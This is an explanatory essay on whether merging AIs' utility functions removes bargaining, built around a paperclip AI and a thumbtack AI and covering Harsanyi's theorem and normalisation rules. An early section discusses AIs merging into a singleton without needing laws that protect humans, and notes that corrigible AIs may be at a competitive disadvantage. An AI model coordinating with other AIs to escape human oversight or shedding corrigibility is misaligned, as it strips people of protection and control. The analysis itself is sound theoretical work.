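# Does merging utility functions remove bargaining, or only move it to the choice of weights?

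## What is utility merging, and which costs of conflict was it meant to remove?

Utility merging is a proposal for how two agents with different goals could avoid fighting or even trading with each other. Together they build a single successor, hand over everything they own, and let it pursue a weighted combination of both goals. People who write about advanced AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008, mostly on mailing lists and forums. It appeals to them because software agents, unlike firms, states and married couples, might be able to write down exactly what each side wants and build a machine to pursue the combined goal. Critics doubt that this removes the conflict, because someone still has to choose the weights.

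### Utilities, efficient outcomes and the fallback

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The total is its expected utility, and an agent is called rational if it takes the action with the highest total. Doubling every number or adding seven to each doesn't change the agent's choices. The choice of scale is therefore harmless for a single agent, but it becomes a problem when someone wants to add two agents' numbers together, because we can't tell from the agents' choices how big one's unit is compared with the other's.

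Suppose one AI, P, values only paperclips and another, T, values only thumbtacks. They have one unit of matter to divide, and x is the share that goes into paperclips. P's utility is √x and T's is √(1 − x), so each gets diminishing returns from matter. The first quarter of the matter takes P halfway from its worst outcome to its best (√0.25 = 0.5), and the other three quarters take it the rest of the way.

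An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no party can gain without another losing, and the set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. In the example, the frontier contains every split that uses all the matter. P's utility squared is x and T's utility squared is 1 − x, so the frontier is the curve uP² + uT² = 1, a quarter of a circle with radius one. If the AIs waste a tenth of the matter, the squares add up to only 0.9, and both AIs would prefer some other split.

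The last piece is the disagreement point, the payoffs each party expects if they reach no agreement. Here that means war, and the winner takes all the matter. Both AIs know that P would win with probability 0.6, so P's expected utility from war is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and T's is 0.4. The squares of these utilities sum to 0.52, so war lies well inside the frontier.

| Share of matter for paperclips (x) | P's utility | T's utility | Compared with war (0.6, 0.4) |
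|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 | P would rather fight |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | P is indifferent, T gains |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | both gain |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.63 | both gain |
| 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.40 | P gains, T is indifferent |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | T would rather fight |

P is exactly as happy with a guaranteed 0.36 of the matter as with a 60% chance at all of it, and T would accept a guaranteed 0.16 instead of fighting. Not fighting therefore leaves a surplus of 0.48 of the matter, and both sides are better off than in a war if P's share, x, is between 0.36 and 0.84.

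The whole surplus comes from the AIs' dislike of gambling, because this war destroys nothing. If they had valued matter in proportion to its amount, a 60% chance of everything would have been worth the same to P as a sure 60%, and neither side would have lost anything in expectation by fighting. Real wars do destroy resources. If this one destroyed half the matter, the expected utilities would fall to about 0.42 and 0.28, and the range of splits that both AIs prefer to war would widen to those giving P a share between 0.18 and 0.92. A more destructive war therefore increases the gain from a deal and widens the range of deals the AIs could disagree about.

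### Trade or merge

Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a short message to the SL4 mailing list on far-future technology, began with two corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade with each other or merge into one, and each option has its own overhead. Trade requires bargaining and contract enforcement, and the firms miss opportunities because one knows something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but raises agency costs, which are the losses an organisation suffers when the people who run it or work in it pursue their own interests instead of the organisation's.

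Dai argued that two AIs have more reason to merge than to stay separate. They can build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI has no separate interests of its own, so there are no ongoing agency costs. Each original AI only has to check, during construction, that the new one will pursue the combined function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

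Dai inferred that, if this analysis holds, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in charge of everything, which maximises a weighted average of the original AIs' utility functions. AIs that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might get the same result if each adopts the common function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone has done so. Dai noted that this second route could stall once only two blocs remain, because no third party would be left. He also flagged the assumption that an intelligence is just a process for optimising something, which he had argued against elsewhere. He tentatively suggested that an intelligence might first satisfy the goals that don't fit this picture, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, and treat whatever remains as optimisation.

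In 2019, Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. By then he thought AIs would probably be able to coordinate easily, with merging as one example of how, and he considered two consequences. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people in an age of far more capable robots could live like retirees in a well-run foreign country, safe as long as the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans couldn't rely on those laws for protection. He also discussed AIs that allow people to shut them down or alter them, a property that safety researchers call corrigibility. Such an AI could apparently not merge with one that lacked the property, which would put corrigible AIs at a disadvantage if merging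 helps AIs compete.

All of this assumes that AIs have utility functions that somebody could extract and add up. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023) challenges that assumption. If AIs turn out to have no explicit utility function, merging theirs makes hardly more sense than merging two people's, and reading another AI's source code may be about as informative as looking at a person's MRI scan. This seems a fair worry about systems built from neural networks, but there are two replies. Two AIs might isolate whichever parts of their networks evaluate outcomes and have the successor optimise a weighted average of the outputs, without writing down a formula. And if only some designs keep those parts separable, the AIs that can merge may outcompete the ones that can't. Neither reply shows that merging will work, and both are guesses about machines that nobody has built. But what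 a merger would achieve if it were feasible is a separate question, which can be worked out with P and T.

### The paperclip and thumbtack version

The best-known version of the idea calls it a values handshake. Humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. If they fight, either might lose and disappear altogether. Both would have to divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons, and the winner might be left so weak that a third party destroys it. The loser might also have a scorched-earth option, in the extreme case one that destroys the universe. Both AIs may also be able to predict who would probably win, which would leave them little reason to fight.

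Two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, could avoid a war by signing a treaty and taking half the universe each. Merging their utility functions is supposed to be better. If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and both sides know it, they replace themselves with an agreed successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Some matter will be better suited to paperclips and some to thumbtacks. The successor can use each kind where it does the most good, while two treaty partners would have to trade it across a border. The merger also leaves a third party that arrives later with one opponent, instead of two it might play off against each other.

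In the example, the simplest reading of a 60-40 mix is x = 0.6, although a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 need not choose this split, because a share of the matter is not the same thing as a weight in the successor's utility function. With this split, both AIs do a good deal better than they would by fighting. P gets a utility of 0.77 instead of the 0.6 it would get from war, and T gets 0.63 instead of 0.4. Neither has to trust the other once the successor is in charge.

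### Two problems inside a conflict

Any conflict of this kind involves two problems. The first is bargaining, in which the parties decide which efficient outcome to aim for. The second is enforcement, which means reaching that outcome without anyone cheating. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either one alone can make a deal fail.

Suppose country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, a war would cost each of them a trillion dollars, and both governments know this. They could instead roll a ten-sided die and let A annex B on nine of the ten faces. Both would prefer this to war, since the odds are the same and each saves a trillion dollars. But if A loses the roll, nothing stops it from invading anyway. Agreeing to the die would therefore cut B's chance of survival from 10% to 1%, so B refuses. Their only problem is that they can't enforce the deal.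 Two children who want the same toy have the opposite problem, because a parent in the room will enforce any deal they make but they can't agree on one.

How much a merger is worth depends partly on which of the two problems does more damage, and people disagree about that. Large companies lose a lot to shirking, to the cost of monitoring it, and to managers who build empires. Academics chase publications partly because a promise to reward papers is easier to keep and check than a promise to reward work on the most important problems. Better bargaining wouldn't help much in either case. Wars and long-running household disputes over who washes the dishes are examples of the other problem, since the parties may trust each other well enough and still want different deals.

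A merger deals directly with contract enforcement, one of Dai's three overheads of trade. Once the successor holds all the assets, no second party is left to break a promise, and one inspection during construction replaces ongoing monitoring. A merger also deals with the opportunities that trading partners miss through unequal information, because the successor knows everything that both parents knew. But that benefit starts only after the merger. While the parents are still negotiating, each may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to look stronger than it is.

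A merger removes only some of the bargaining. Two AIs that trade forever have to bargain over every exchange, while a merged agent never bargains with itself, so merging removes every round after the first. The first round remains because, in Dai's description, each parent verifies that the successor will optimise "the agreed upon utility function", and the parents have to bargain to agree on that function.

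Two superintelligences that compute the odds of a war and build the matching successor without haggling are still bargaining in the broad sense of the term. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, Anthony DiGiovanni follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in applying the term to any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including litigation and diplomacy. DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* defines a bargaining problem as a situation where several agents have different preferences over Pareto-efficient outcomes. P and T fit that definition because every split from x = 0.36 to x = 0.84 is efficient and at least as good as war for both, but P wants the top of that range and T wants the bottom.

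The objection to utility merging is that it carries out a deal the parties must reach by some other means. A successor with one set of weights will give paperclips 0.4 of the matter, another will give them 0.8, and either successor saves both parents from the war. Both outcomes lie on the frontier, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one. The 60-40 rule settles the choice by using the odds of military victory, so the stronger party gets more of what it wants, and perhaps the party with the nastier threat does too. T could fairly ask why military odds should matter to an agreement meant to prevent fighting. An even split would also leave both of them better off than war, at 0.71 each, and T would much prefer it. If P answers that it will go to war unless it gets its 60%, the two AIs are bargaining in the ordinary sense, and the values of their successor depend on who gives way.

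## Why does a merged agent need weights, and what do the weights do?

P and T could try to do without weights by telling their successor to put 60% of everything into paperclips. This works badly when some matter suits one product better than the other. Suppose half of their one unit of matter is iron and half is brass, and that, for now, each AI's utility is proportional to what it gets. A unit of iron is worth 1 to P and 0.5 to T, while a unit of brass is worth 0.5 to P and 1 to T. A successor that divides each metal 60-40 gives P a utility of 0.45 and T a utility of 0.30. If it put all the iron into paperclips and all the brass into thumbtacks, each parent would get 0.50, so both would prefer that to the 60-40 rule.

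The parents could add an exception for metals, but their successor will face many other choices, including gambles, and it needs a way to rank its options in all of them. Under fairly mild assumptions, the only rankings that never go against a preference both parents share are weighted sums of the parents' utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how a society should rank risky alternatives when its members want different things. In a merger, the successor takes the place of society. His theorem assumes that the parties and the successor all maximise expected utility and agree about the probabilities. It also assumes that whenever every party is indifferent between two gambles, the successor is too. Under these assumptions, the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties'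 utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this for two people dividing fruit, and a version of their argument works for P and T with their usual square-root utilities. Take the split that gives paperclips 0.36 of the matter, which P values at 0.6 and T at 0.8. The successor could also waste all the matter, which is worth 0 to both. Let the successor's own utility be 0 for waste, a for a world of nothing but paperclips and b for a world of nothing but thumbtacks. Now compare two gambles:

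- a 50% chance of the 0.36 split and a 50% chance of waste;
- a 30% chance of all paperclips, a 40% chance of all thumbtacks and a 30% chance of waste.

P expects a utility of 0.3 from either gamble and T expects 0.4, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and the successor must be too. Half its utility for the split therefore equals 0.3a + 0.4b, so its utility for the split is 0.6a + 0.8b. The same steps work for every other split, so the successor's utility for any split is a times P's utility plus b times T's.

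The weights are a and b, and the argument works whatever their values are. They record how good the successor considers a world of paperclips compared with a world of thumbtacks, which is what P and T disagree about. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, point out that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't identify the weights, and they add axioms that do. Amartya Sen had a related complaint that a proper foundation for adding up utilities would keep the weights the same when the utilities change (discussed in Mongin 1994). Harsanyi's conditions apply to one set of utility functions at a time, so T's weight could have been different if T had wanted staples.

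The conditions don't guarantee that both parties get a positive weight. With the indifference condition alone, b could be negative, and the successor would then try to prevent thumbtacks. A stronger condition rules this out by requiring the successor to find one gamble at least as good as another whenever every party does. But that still allows a weight of zero. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, a paper about two parties who build a machine to act for both, Critch (2017) observes that serving the first party with no regard for the second is Pareto optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. If the successor must also prefer any change that helps one party and harms nobody, T's weight has to be positive, but it can be as small as P likes, and a weight of one in a thousand would get T about a millionth of the matter.

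Harsanyi's own proof had a gap. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace it to an unstated assumption that the parties' outcomes can be freely recombined, so that P's best outcome could occur together with T's best. P and T violate this assumption because they can't both have all the matter. The argument above doesn't need it because the AIs can always waste matter. Fishburn, in *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem*, and Border, in *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985), proved the general result without the assumption, but more than one set of weights may then describe the same successor.

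The result also holds approximately under small violations of the Pareto conditions. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the conditions fail by at most some fixed amount, the successor's utility function lies within half that amount of a weighted sum. The result is less robust to dropping expected utility. Zuber (2015) tried to extend the theorem to a wide class of other models of choice under uncertainty, and found that consistent aggregation is impossible unless everyone maximises expected utility and holds the same beliefs. The theorem therefore offers little help to AIs that have no coherent utility function.

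### Choosing weights is choosing an outcome

Harsanyi's theorem starts with a well-behaved successor and derives weights. Critch works in the other direction and proves that a policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises the weighted sum for some pair of non-negative weights that add up to one. In the proof, the machine can pick between policies at random before it starts, so any average of two achievable pairs of expected utilities is also achievable. The set of achievable pairs therefore has no dents, and a straight line can touch its outer edge at any point.

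On a graph with P's utility on the horizontal axis and T's on the vertical axis, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Moving the line outwards raises the sum, so the successor chooses the outcome where the line is as far out as it can go while still touching the frontier.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor treats one unit of P's utility as worth 1.5 units of T's. It keeps moving matter into paperclips until a further small gain for P would lower T's utility by 1.5 times as much. On the quarter circle from the example, this happens where P's utility is 1.5 times T's. Each AI's share of the matter is the square of its utility, so paperclips get 2.25 times as much matter as thumbtacks, or 69% of it. If P's weight is w and T's is 1 − w, paperclips get a share of w² / (w² + (1 − w)²).

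| Weight on P | Share of matter for paperclips | P's utility | T's utility | Compared with war (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.92 | P would rather fight |
| 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.80 | P is indifferent, T gains |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | both gain |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.63 | both gain |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.55 | both gain |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.24 | T would rather fight |

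Both AIs prefer the merger to war when P's weight is between about 0.43 and 0.70. P wants 0.70 and T wants 0.43. This is the old dispute over shares between 0.36 and 0.84, now measured in weights, and moving it into the successor's utility function hasn't made it smaller.

The parties could also agree on an outcome first and then derive the weights from it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, prefers this order and notes that only one set of weights fits the chosen point if the frontier is smooth there. The weights then only describe a bargain the parties made over the outcome.

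If T's weight is zero, the successor has no reason to save matter that is useless for paperclips but good for thumbtacks. This can be fixed by having the successor maximise in rounds, each time choosing among the outcomes that earlier rounds left tied. Che, Kim and colleagues (2024) show that any Pareto-optimal outcome can be read as the result of a sequence of negotiations, in which the weights for each round are the parties' relative bargaining powers. This is an interpretation of the mathematics and no evidence about how actual negotiations go, but it fits the critics' view of what the weights are.

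### Weights are not shares

In the story, the two AIs agree on a 60-40 mix, but that doesn't specify what the successor should do. If 60-40 refers to the weights, paperclips get 69% of the matter. If it refers to the division of matter, the weights have to be about 0.55 and 0.45. It could also refer to a lottery, with a 60% chance of a successor that makes only paperclips and a 40% chance of one that makes only thumbtacks. T gets a utility of 0.63 if 60-40 is the division of matter, 0.55 if it is the weights, and 0.40 if it is the lottery, which is no better for T than going to war.

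The gap between the weights and the shares depends on how quickly the returns to matter diminish. If both utilities were logarithms of the amount of matter, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would produce exactly a 60-40 division. If both were linear, so that P's utility was x and T's was 1 − x, the same weights would produce only paperclips, because matter would always add to the weighted sum at a rate of 0.6 as paperclips and only 0.4 as thumbtacks. T would get nothing from this merger and 0.4 from war, so it would refuse.

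All these weights assume that both utility scales run from 0 at the worst outcome to 1 at the best. On other scales, the same weights would mean something different, so an agreement on 60-40 is incomplete until the parties also agree on the scales. If the AIs took 60-40 from the odds of war, they would still have to decide which of the three readings those odds support, and P and T would give different answers.

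### Why separate agents need the same weights

Dai's second route to a merger was for each AI to rewrite itself to pursue a common utility function. This might not require full agreement, since P could adopt a compromise that leans towards paperclips and T one that leans towards thumbtacks. Treutlein's model covers this kind of case, with agents in distant parts of a large universe who can't communicate. Each agent decides how much of its own resources to use for the others' goals.

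Suppose P and T each control one unit of matter, in different galaxies. Each AI's utility is the square root of the amount of its product in one galaxy plus the square root of the amount in the other. If each serves only its own goal, each gets a utility of 1. If each puts a weight of 0.8 on its own goal and 0.2 on the other's, both get 1.21. If each puts 0.6 on its own goal and 0.4 on the other's, both get 1.39, and with equal weights both get 1.41.

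The loss comes from unequal exchange rates. When each AI puts 0.6 on its own goal, P can give up about 0.02 utility in its own galaxy to give T about 0.03 more, and T can do the same for P in the other galaxy. Each ends up about 0.01 ahead, and they can keep making such swaps until the exchange rates in the two galaxies are equal, which happens when the AIs use the same weights.

Treutlein proves two results for any number of parties, assuming that each party's utility is a sum of separate contributions from everyone's actions. If all the parties maximise the same weighted sum, with a positive weight on everyone, the overall result is Pareto optimal. If any two parties use different weights and the boundary of what each party can achieve is smooth, the overall result is not Pareto optimal. The assumption of separate contributions excludes goals such as a high average level of happiness across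 the universe, because the value of one party's contribution then depends on what the others do.

A single successor has only one set of weights, so it gets these gains automatically. This is an advantage of merging over separate compromises, although in the example it's small unless the AIs heavily favour their own goals. But it doesn't determine which weights to use. If both AIs adopted 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for thumbtacks, P would get 1.66 and T 1.11, which is just as efficient as 1.41 each.

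### Kinks and flat stretches

So far the frontier has been a smooth curve, so each set of weights has led to one outcome, and each outcome strictly between the two extremes has come from one set of weights. At a kink, many weights lead to the same outcome. In the iron and brass case, any weight on P between one third and two thirds makes the successor put all the iron into paperclips and all the brass into thumbtacks. In a similar example from Critch, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. The robot cuts the cake in half for any weight on Alice between one third and two thirds. Parties in this position don't need to agree exactly on the weights. Treutlein notes that separate agents can also use slightly different weights at a kink without losing anything.

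Flat stretches of the frontier cause the opposite problem. If P and T have linear utilities and all the matter is alike, the frontier is a straight line from all paperclips to all thumbtacks. A weight on P above one half gives P everything, and a weight below one half gives it nothing. At exactly one half, the successor is indifferent between all the splits, so no weights make it aim for 60-40. Critch lists this among the problems a theory of negotiation still has to solve, since the weights may pick out only a flat piece of the frontier, and some points on it may leave a party worse off than having no deal.

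One remedy is a tie-breaking rule, such as telling the successor to choose the 60-40 split from the outcomes that maximise the equally weighted sum. Another is to draw lots once, before the successor starts work, with a 60% chance of all paperclips. AIs with linear utilities value this gamble as much as the 60-40 split. The parents have to arrange the draw themselves, because a successor with equal weights gains nothing from one. Critch suggests changing the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved and each set of weights picks out a single point again.

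A flat frontier can be dangerous for agents that stay separate, even when they have agreed on the weights. In one of Treutlein's examples, each of two players can produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and they hope to get 1 each. If the first player produces 2 for itself and −1 for the second, while the second produces 0.5 for each, they end up with 2.5 and −0.5. Both have maximised the equally weighted sum, but the second player would have had 0 without a deal and is now worse off. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, because they require the players' separate frontiers to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope. That seems reasonable for agents with different resources, but two AIs with linear utilities and one uniform stock of matter automatically have a straight frontier.

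For those two AIs, the weights hardly matter. Equal weights are the only ones both could accept, since any others would give everything to one side and the other would rather fight. They would have to bargain over the tie-breaking rule instead. If war destroyed half the matter, P could expect 0.3 from fighting and T could expect 0.2. Both would then do better than war under any rule that gave paperclips between 30% and 80% of the matter, but they would disagree about the exact share.

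## Can a neutral scale fix the weights without bargaining?

P and T might try to avoid bargaining over weights by giving their two utility functions equal weight. If both use the usual scale from 0 to 1, the successor splits the matter evenly. But T could use a scale from 0 to 100 without misrepresenting its preferences, since its own choices would stay the same. The successor would then maximise √x + 100√(1 − x), which gives about one ten-thousandth of the matter to paperclips and the rest to T's goals.

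### Equal weights on which scale?

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, met the same difficulty when looking for a compromise between distant agents like those in Treutlein's model. He argues that dropping the weights and adding up the utilities is "merely passing the buck" to the choice of scale. Doubling T's scale has the same effect on the successor as doubling T's weight.

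A neutral scale would need an interpersonal comparison of utility, a claim that one party's gain is larger than another's. The parties' choices can't establish such a claim, but people compare each other's preferences all the time, and the comparisons often seem reasonable. It's harder to see what would justify a comparison between an AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks.

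A normalisation is a rule that picks one scale for each utility function. If it applies the same formula to everyone, P and T might accept the result without bargaining.

### Arguments for treating the parties alike

Harsanyi favoured equal weights and defended them with a thought experiment in which someone must divide the matter before learning whether they will be P or T, with an even chance of each. Their expected utility is half of P's utility plus half of T's, so they would choose equal weights. This is an attractive model of impartiality, but it assumes a common scale instead of providing one. The person must compare life as P in a world of paperclips with life as T in a world of thumbtacks, and Harsanyi relied on their judgement for that comparison.

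Range normalisation provides a scale without asking for anybody's judgement. It replaces the utility u(o) of each outcome o by

(u(o) − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u),

so that everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, study the rule that adds up utilities on this scale. They start from axioms that the economist Kenneth Arrow had used to prove that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, makes society's ranking of two options depend only on how each member ranks those two. That leaves no room for how strongly anyone prefers one to the other. Dhillon and Mertens relax the axiom so that intensity can count, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the modified list.

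If we relax it, an outcome nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose some disaster is as far below zero for T as a world of thumbtacks is above it, but is no worse for P than having no paperclips. T's utility now runs from −1 to 1. Range normalisation halves it, so the successor gives paperclips 80% of the matter instead of 50%, even though neither AI intended to cause the disaster.

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule with a shorter argument. They measure the strength of a preference in probabilities. If paperclips' share of the matter rises from 0.36 to 0.64, P's utility rises from 0.6 to 0.8, which is worth as much to P as a 20-percentage-point increase in its chance of getting everything. T's utility falls from 0.8 to 0.6, an equal loss. Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom requires an observer to be indifferent when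 two parties' preferences conflict and are equally strong. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer maximises a weighted sum with some weights a and b, so indifference requires 0.6a + 0.8b to equal 0.8a + 0.6b, which is true only if a = b.

Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives another derivation, but Karni and Weymark report a counterexample to one of the results behind a 1998 version of it. Their own proof doesn't depend on that result, but it does assume that 20 percentage points mean as much for one party as for another, which they acknowledge is a moral judgement. This premise treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they don't. P could accept the whole proof as an account of what an impartial observer would do, but object that P is not an impartial observer.

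Variance normalisation uses all the outcomes instead of only the best and the worst. It replaces u(o) by

(u(o) − average u) / (standard deviation of u),

where the standard deviation measures how widely the utilities spread around their average. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend it mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, a problem with the same mathematics. They want theories in which the person has equal confidence to have "equal say" over what the person does, and they offer two ways of making that precise.

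One argument for equalising standard deviations is geometric. A theory that is indifferent between all options has no influence on the decision, so a theory's distance from indifference can measure its influence. If a theory rates two options at 4 and 1, the nearest indifferent theory rates both at 2.5, and the distance between the two theories on a graph is 2.12. A theory that rates the options at 3 and 4 is only 0.71 from indifference, so by this measure it has a third as much influence. The distance is proportional to the standard deviation of a theory's ratings, so equalising one equalises the other.

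The other argument uses the idea of voting power. If nobody knows how confidence will be divided among the theories, a tiny increase in confidence in any one of them should improve the expected decision, as measured by that theory, by the same amount whichever theory it is. MacAskill and colleagues prove that only variance normalisation achieves this. Both arguments are attractive for a merger because neither depends on who would win a war.

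Their conclusion is tentative, because other assumptions lead to other rules. If distance means the largest gap on any single option, the geometric argument supports range normalisation. If voting power means the chance of changing the decision, regardless of how much the change matters, the second argument supports a rule based on the average difference between pairs of options.

### Neutral rules disagree with each other

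These differences don't affect the division when P and T have their usual utilities. The two AIs are mirror images, so if every split counts equally, any rule that applies one formula to both divides the matter evenly. The rules give different divisions if T's utility is instead its share of the matter, 1 − x, while P's is still √x.

| What the rule makes equal for P and T | Share of matter for paperclips | P's utility | T's utility |
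|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus lowest | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Highest minus lowest (range) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Variance | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Average difference between two options | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Highest minus average | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

All six rules treat P and T alike, yet the share of matter that goes to paperclips ranges from 14% to 56%. T has strong reason to consider the first rule the fairest, and P has strong reason to favor the last. If P could expect a utility of 0.6 from war, it would rather fight than accept either of the first two rules.

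MacAskill and colleagues reject the first and last rules on the list because each treats a theory with a few terrible outcomes differently from its mirror image, a theory with a few wonderful ones. They reject range normalisation because of cases like the following. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that sorts acts into permissible and forbidden and forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie mustn't lie, even if her confidence in the second theory were one in a hundred million.

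Oesterheld describes a similar case with two equally powerful agents. One cares above all about a state of the world that it can rarely bring about, and the other divides all states into good and bad. Most decisions barely affect the first agent's utility on a 0-to-1 scale, but they often change the second agent's chance of getting a full point. The range-normalised sum therefore nearly always favours the second agent, and the first has little reason to join. Variance normalisation helps by giving the first agent more weight. If the rare state made up 1% of the possibilities and good states made up half, the first agent's weight would be about five times the second's.

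In the table, the three rules that survive these objections give paperclips between 38% and 41% of the matter, so the choice between these rules makes little difference. But they all need a probability for each option, and those probabilities can affect the result far more than the choice of rule. With the usual square-root utilities, variance normalisation gives paperclips half the matter if every split is equally likely. If we count only the splits that give paperclips at least half, and treat those as equally likely, it gives them 80%. MacAskill and colleagues suggest using the probabilities that a decision-maker started with before learning anything about the world. That determines the probabilities for a single person, but P and T may have started with different ones.

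They could avoid the issue by rescaling for each decision, using only the options available at the time. MacAskill and colleagues show that this can produce cycles, in which the successor picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can also recommend a sequence of choices that every theory involved considers worse than the opposite sequence. A successor that fixes its weights once and plans the whole sequence avoids this, because a plan that is worse for both parties has a lower weighted sum.

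Utility could also be measured in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect, instead of being scaled by averages or ranges. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this in 1881, and Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) revive the idea. It might suit people, whose senses are roughly alike, but an AI could perhaps raise its weight by installing sensors that detect smaller changes.

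### What a stronger party can refuse

Even if P and T agreed on which rule is the fairest, one of them might do better without it. Oesterheld imagines a compromise between a millionaire and a beggar who want different things. With equal weights, half of the millionaire's resources go to the beggar's wishes, and the millionaire gets little in return. Oesterheld adds that some other compromise may benefit both, so the problem is the equal weights rather than cooperation itself.

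Treutlein makes the same objection to variance normalisation, using an example in which two players each choose between two actions. Without a deal, each player takes the action that is better for itself, and both get 0. Treutlein subtracts each player's average payoff, −2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, and divides by a measure of spread, which is 10 for both.

| Actions | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Sum after scaling |
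|---|---|---|---|
| Both take their own best action | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

The scaled sum is highest when only player 1 switches. Player 1 then loses one unit and player 2 gains three, so player 1 would refuse. But this example is limited evidence against variance normalisation, because no outcome in the table gives player 1 more than 0, so no rule could have made it better off. Treutlein's own model also requires that every player can gain from some deal. A defender of variance normalisation could reply that these two players should never have tried to compromise.

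P and T are a cleaner test, since peace can always benefit both of them. Range and variance normalisation both lead to an even split, which gives each AI a utility of 0.707. P's expected utility from a war equals its probability of winning, so P refuses the even split if that probability is above 70.7%. If it is 75%, both AIs would prefer to war any split that gives paperclips between 56% and 94% of the matter, but the neutral rule's even split is outside that range. Treutlein's objection therefore holds even where everyone can gain.

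How often this happens depends on how destructive war is. If a war destroyed half the matter, even a certain winner would get only 0.707, so P would have no reason to prefer fighting to an even split. If it destroyed a tenth, P would refuse once its chance of winning passed about 75%.

The parties might also agree on a neutral rule before they know which of them is stronger. Oesterheld gives an example with two agents and a cake machine. Agent 1 values strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes, and each will choose between getting one unit of cake itself and giving the other agent 1.2 units. If the flavour is vanilla and both serve themselves, agent 1 gets a utility of 1 and agent 2 gets 2. With equal weights, all the cake goes to agent 2, who gets 4.4 while agent 1 gets nothing. If both flavours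 are equally likely, each agent expects 2.2 from equal weights today and only 1.5 from no cooperation, so both would like to commit now, although one of them will regret it tomorrow.

The same reasoning works for P and T if each has an even chance of turning out to be the AI with the 75% odds. Each then expects 0.5 from war and 0.707 from an even split. But two AIs that meet after building their armies already know which is stronger, and P would have to honour an agreement it never made. Oesterheld thinks agents should commit early to choices of this kind. Treutlein replies that even agents who reason this way have some beliefs about their position from the start, and the deal has to look good to them given those beliefs.

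A neutral scale is more useful when both parties would accept its result anyway. At P's usual odds of 60%, the even split is one of many deals that both prefer to war. Treutlein suggests that a simple bargaining solution with plausible axioms behind it can serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to find it obvious too. An even split could play the same role, and T could defend it as fair without mentioning armies. This gives P a reason to settle quickly, but it doesn't stop P from holding out for more or persuade P to accept less than it expects from war.

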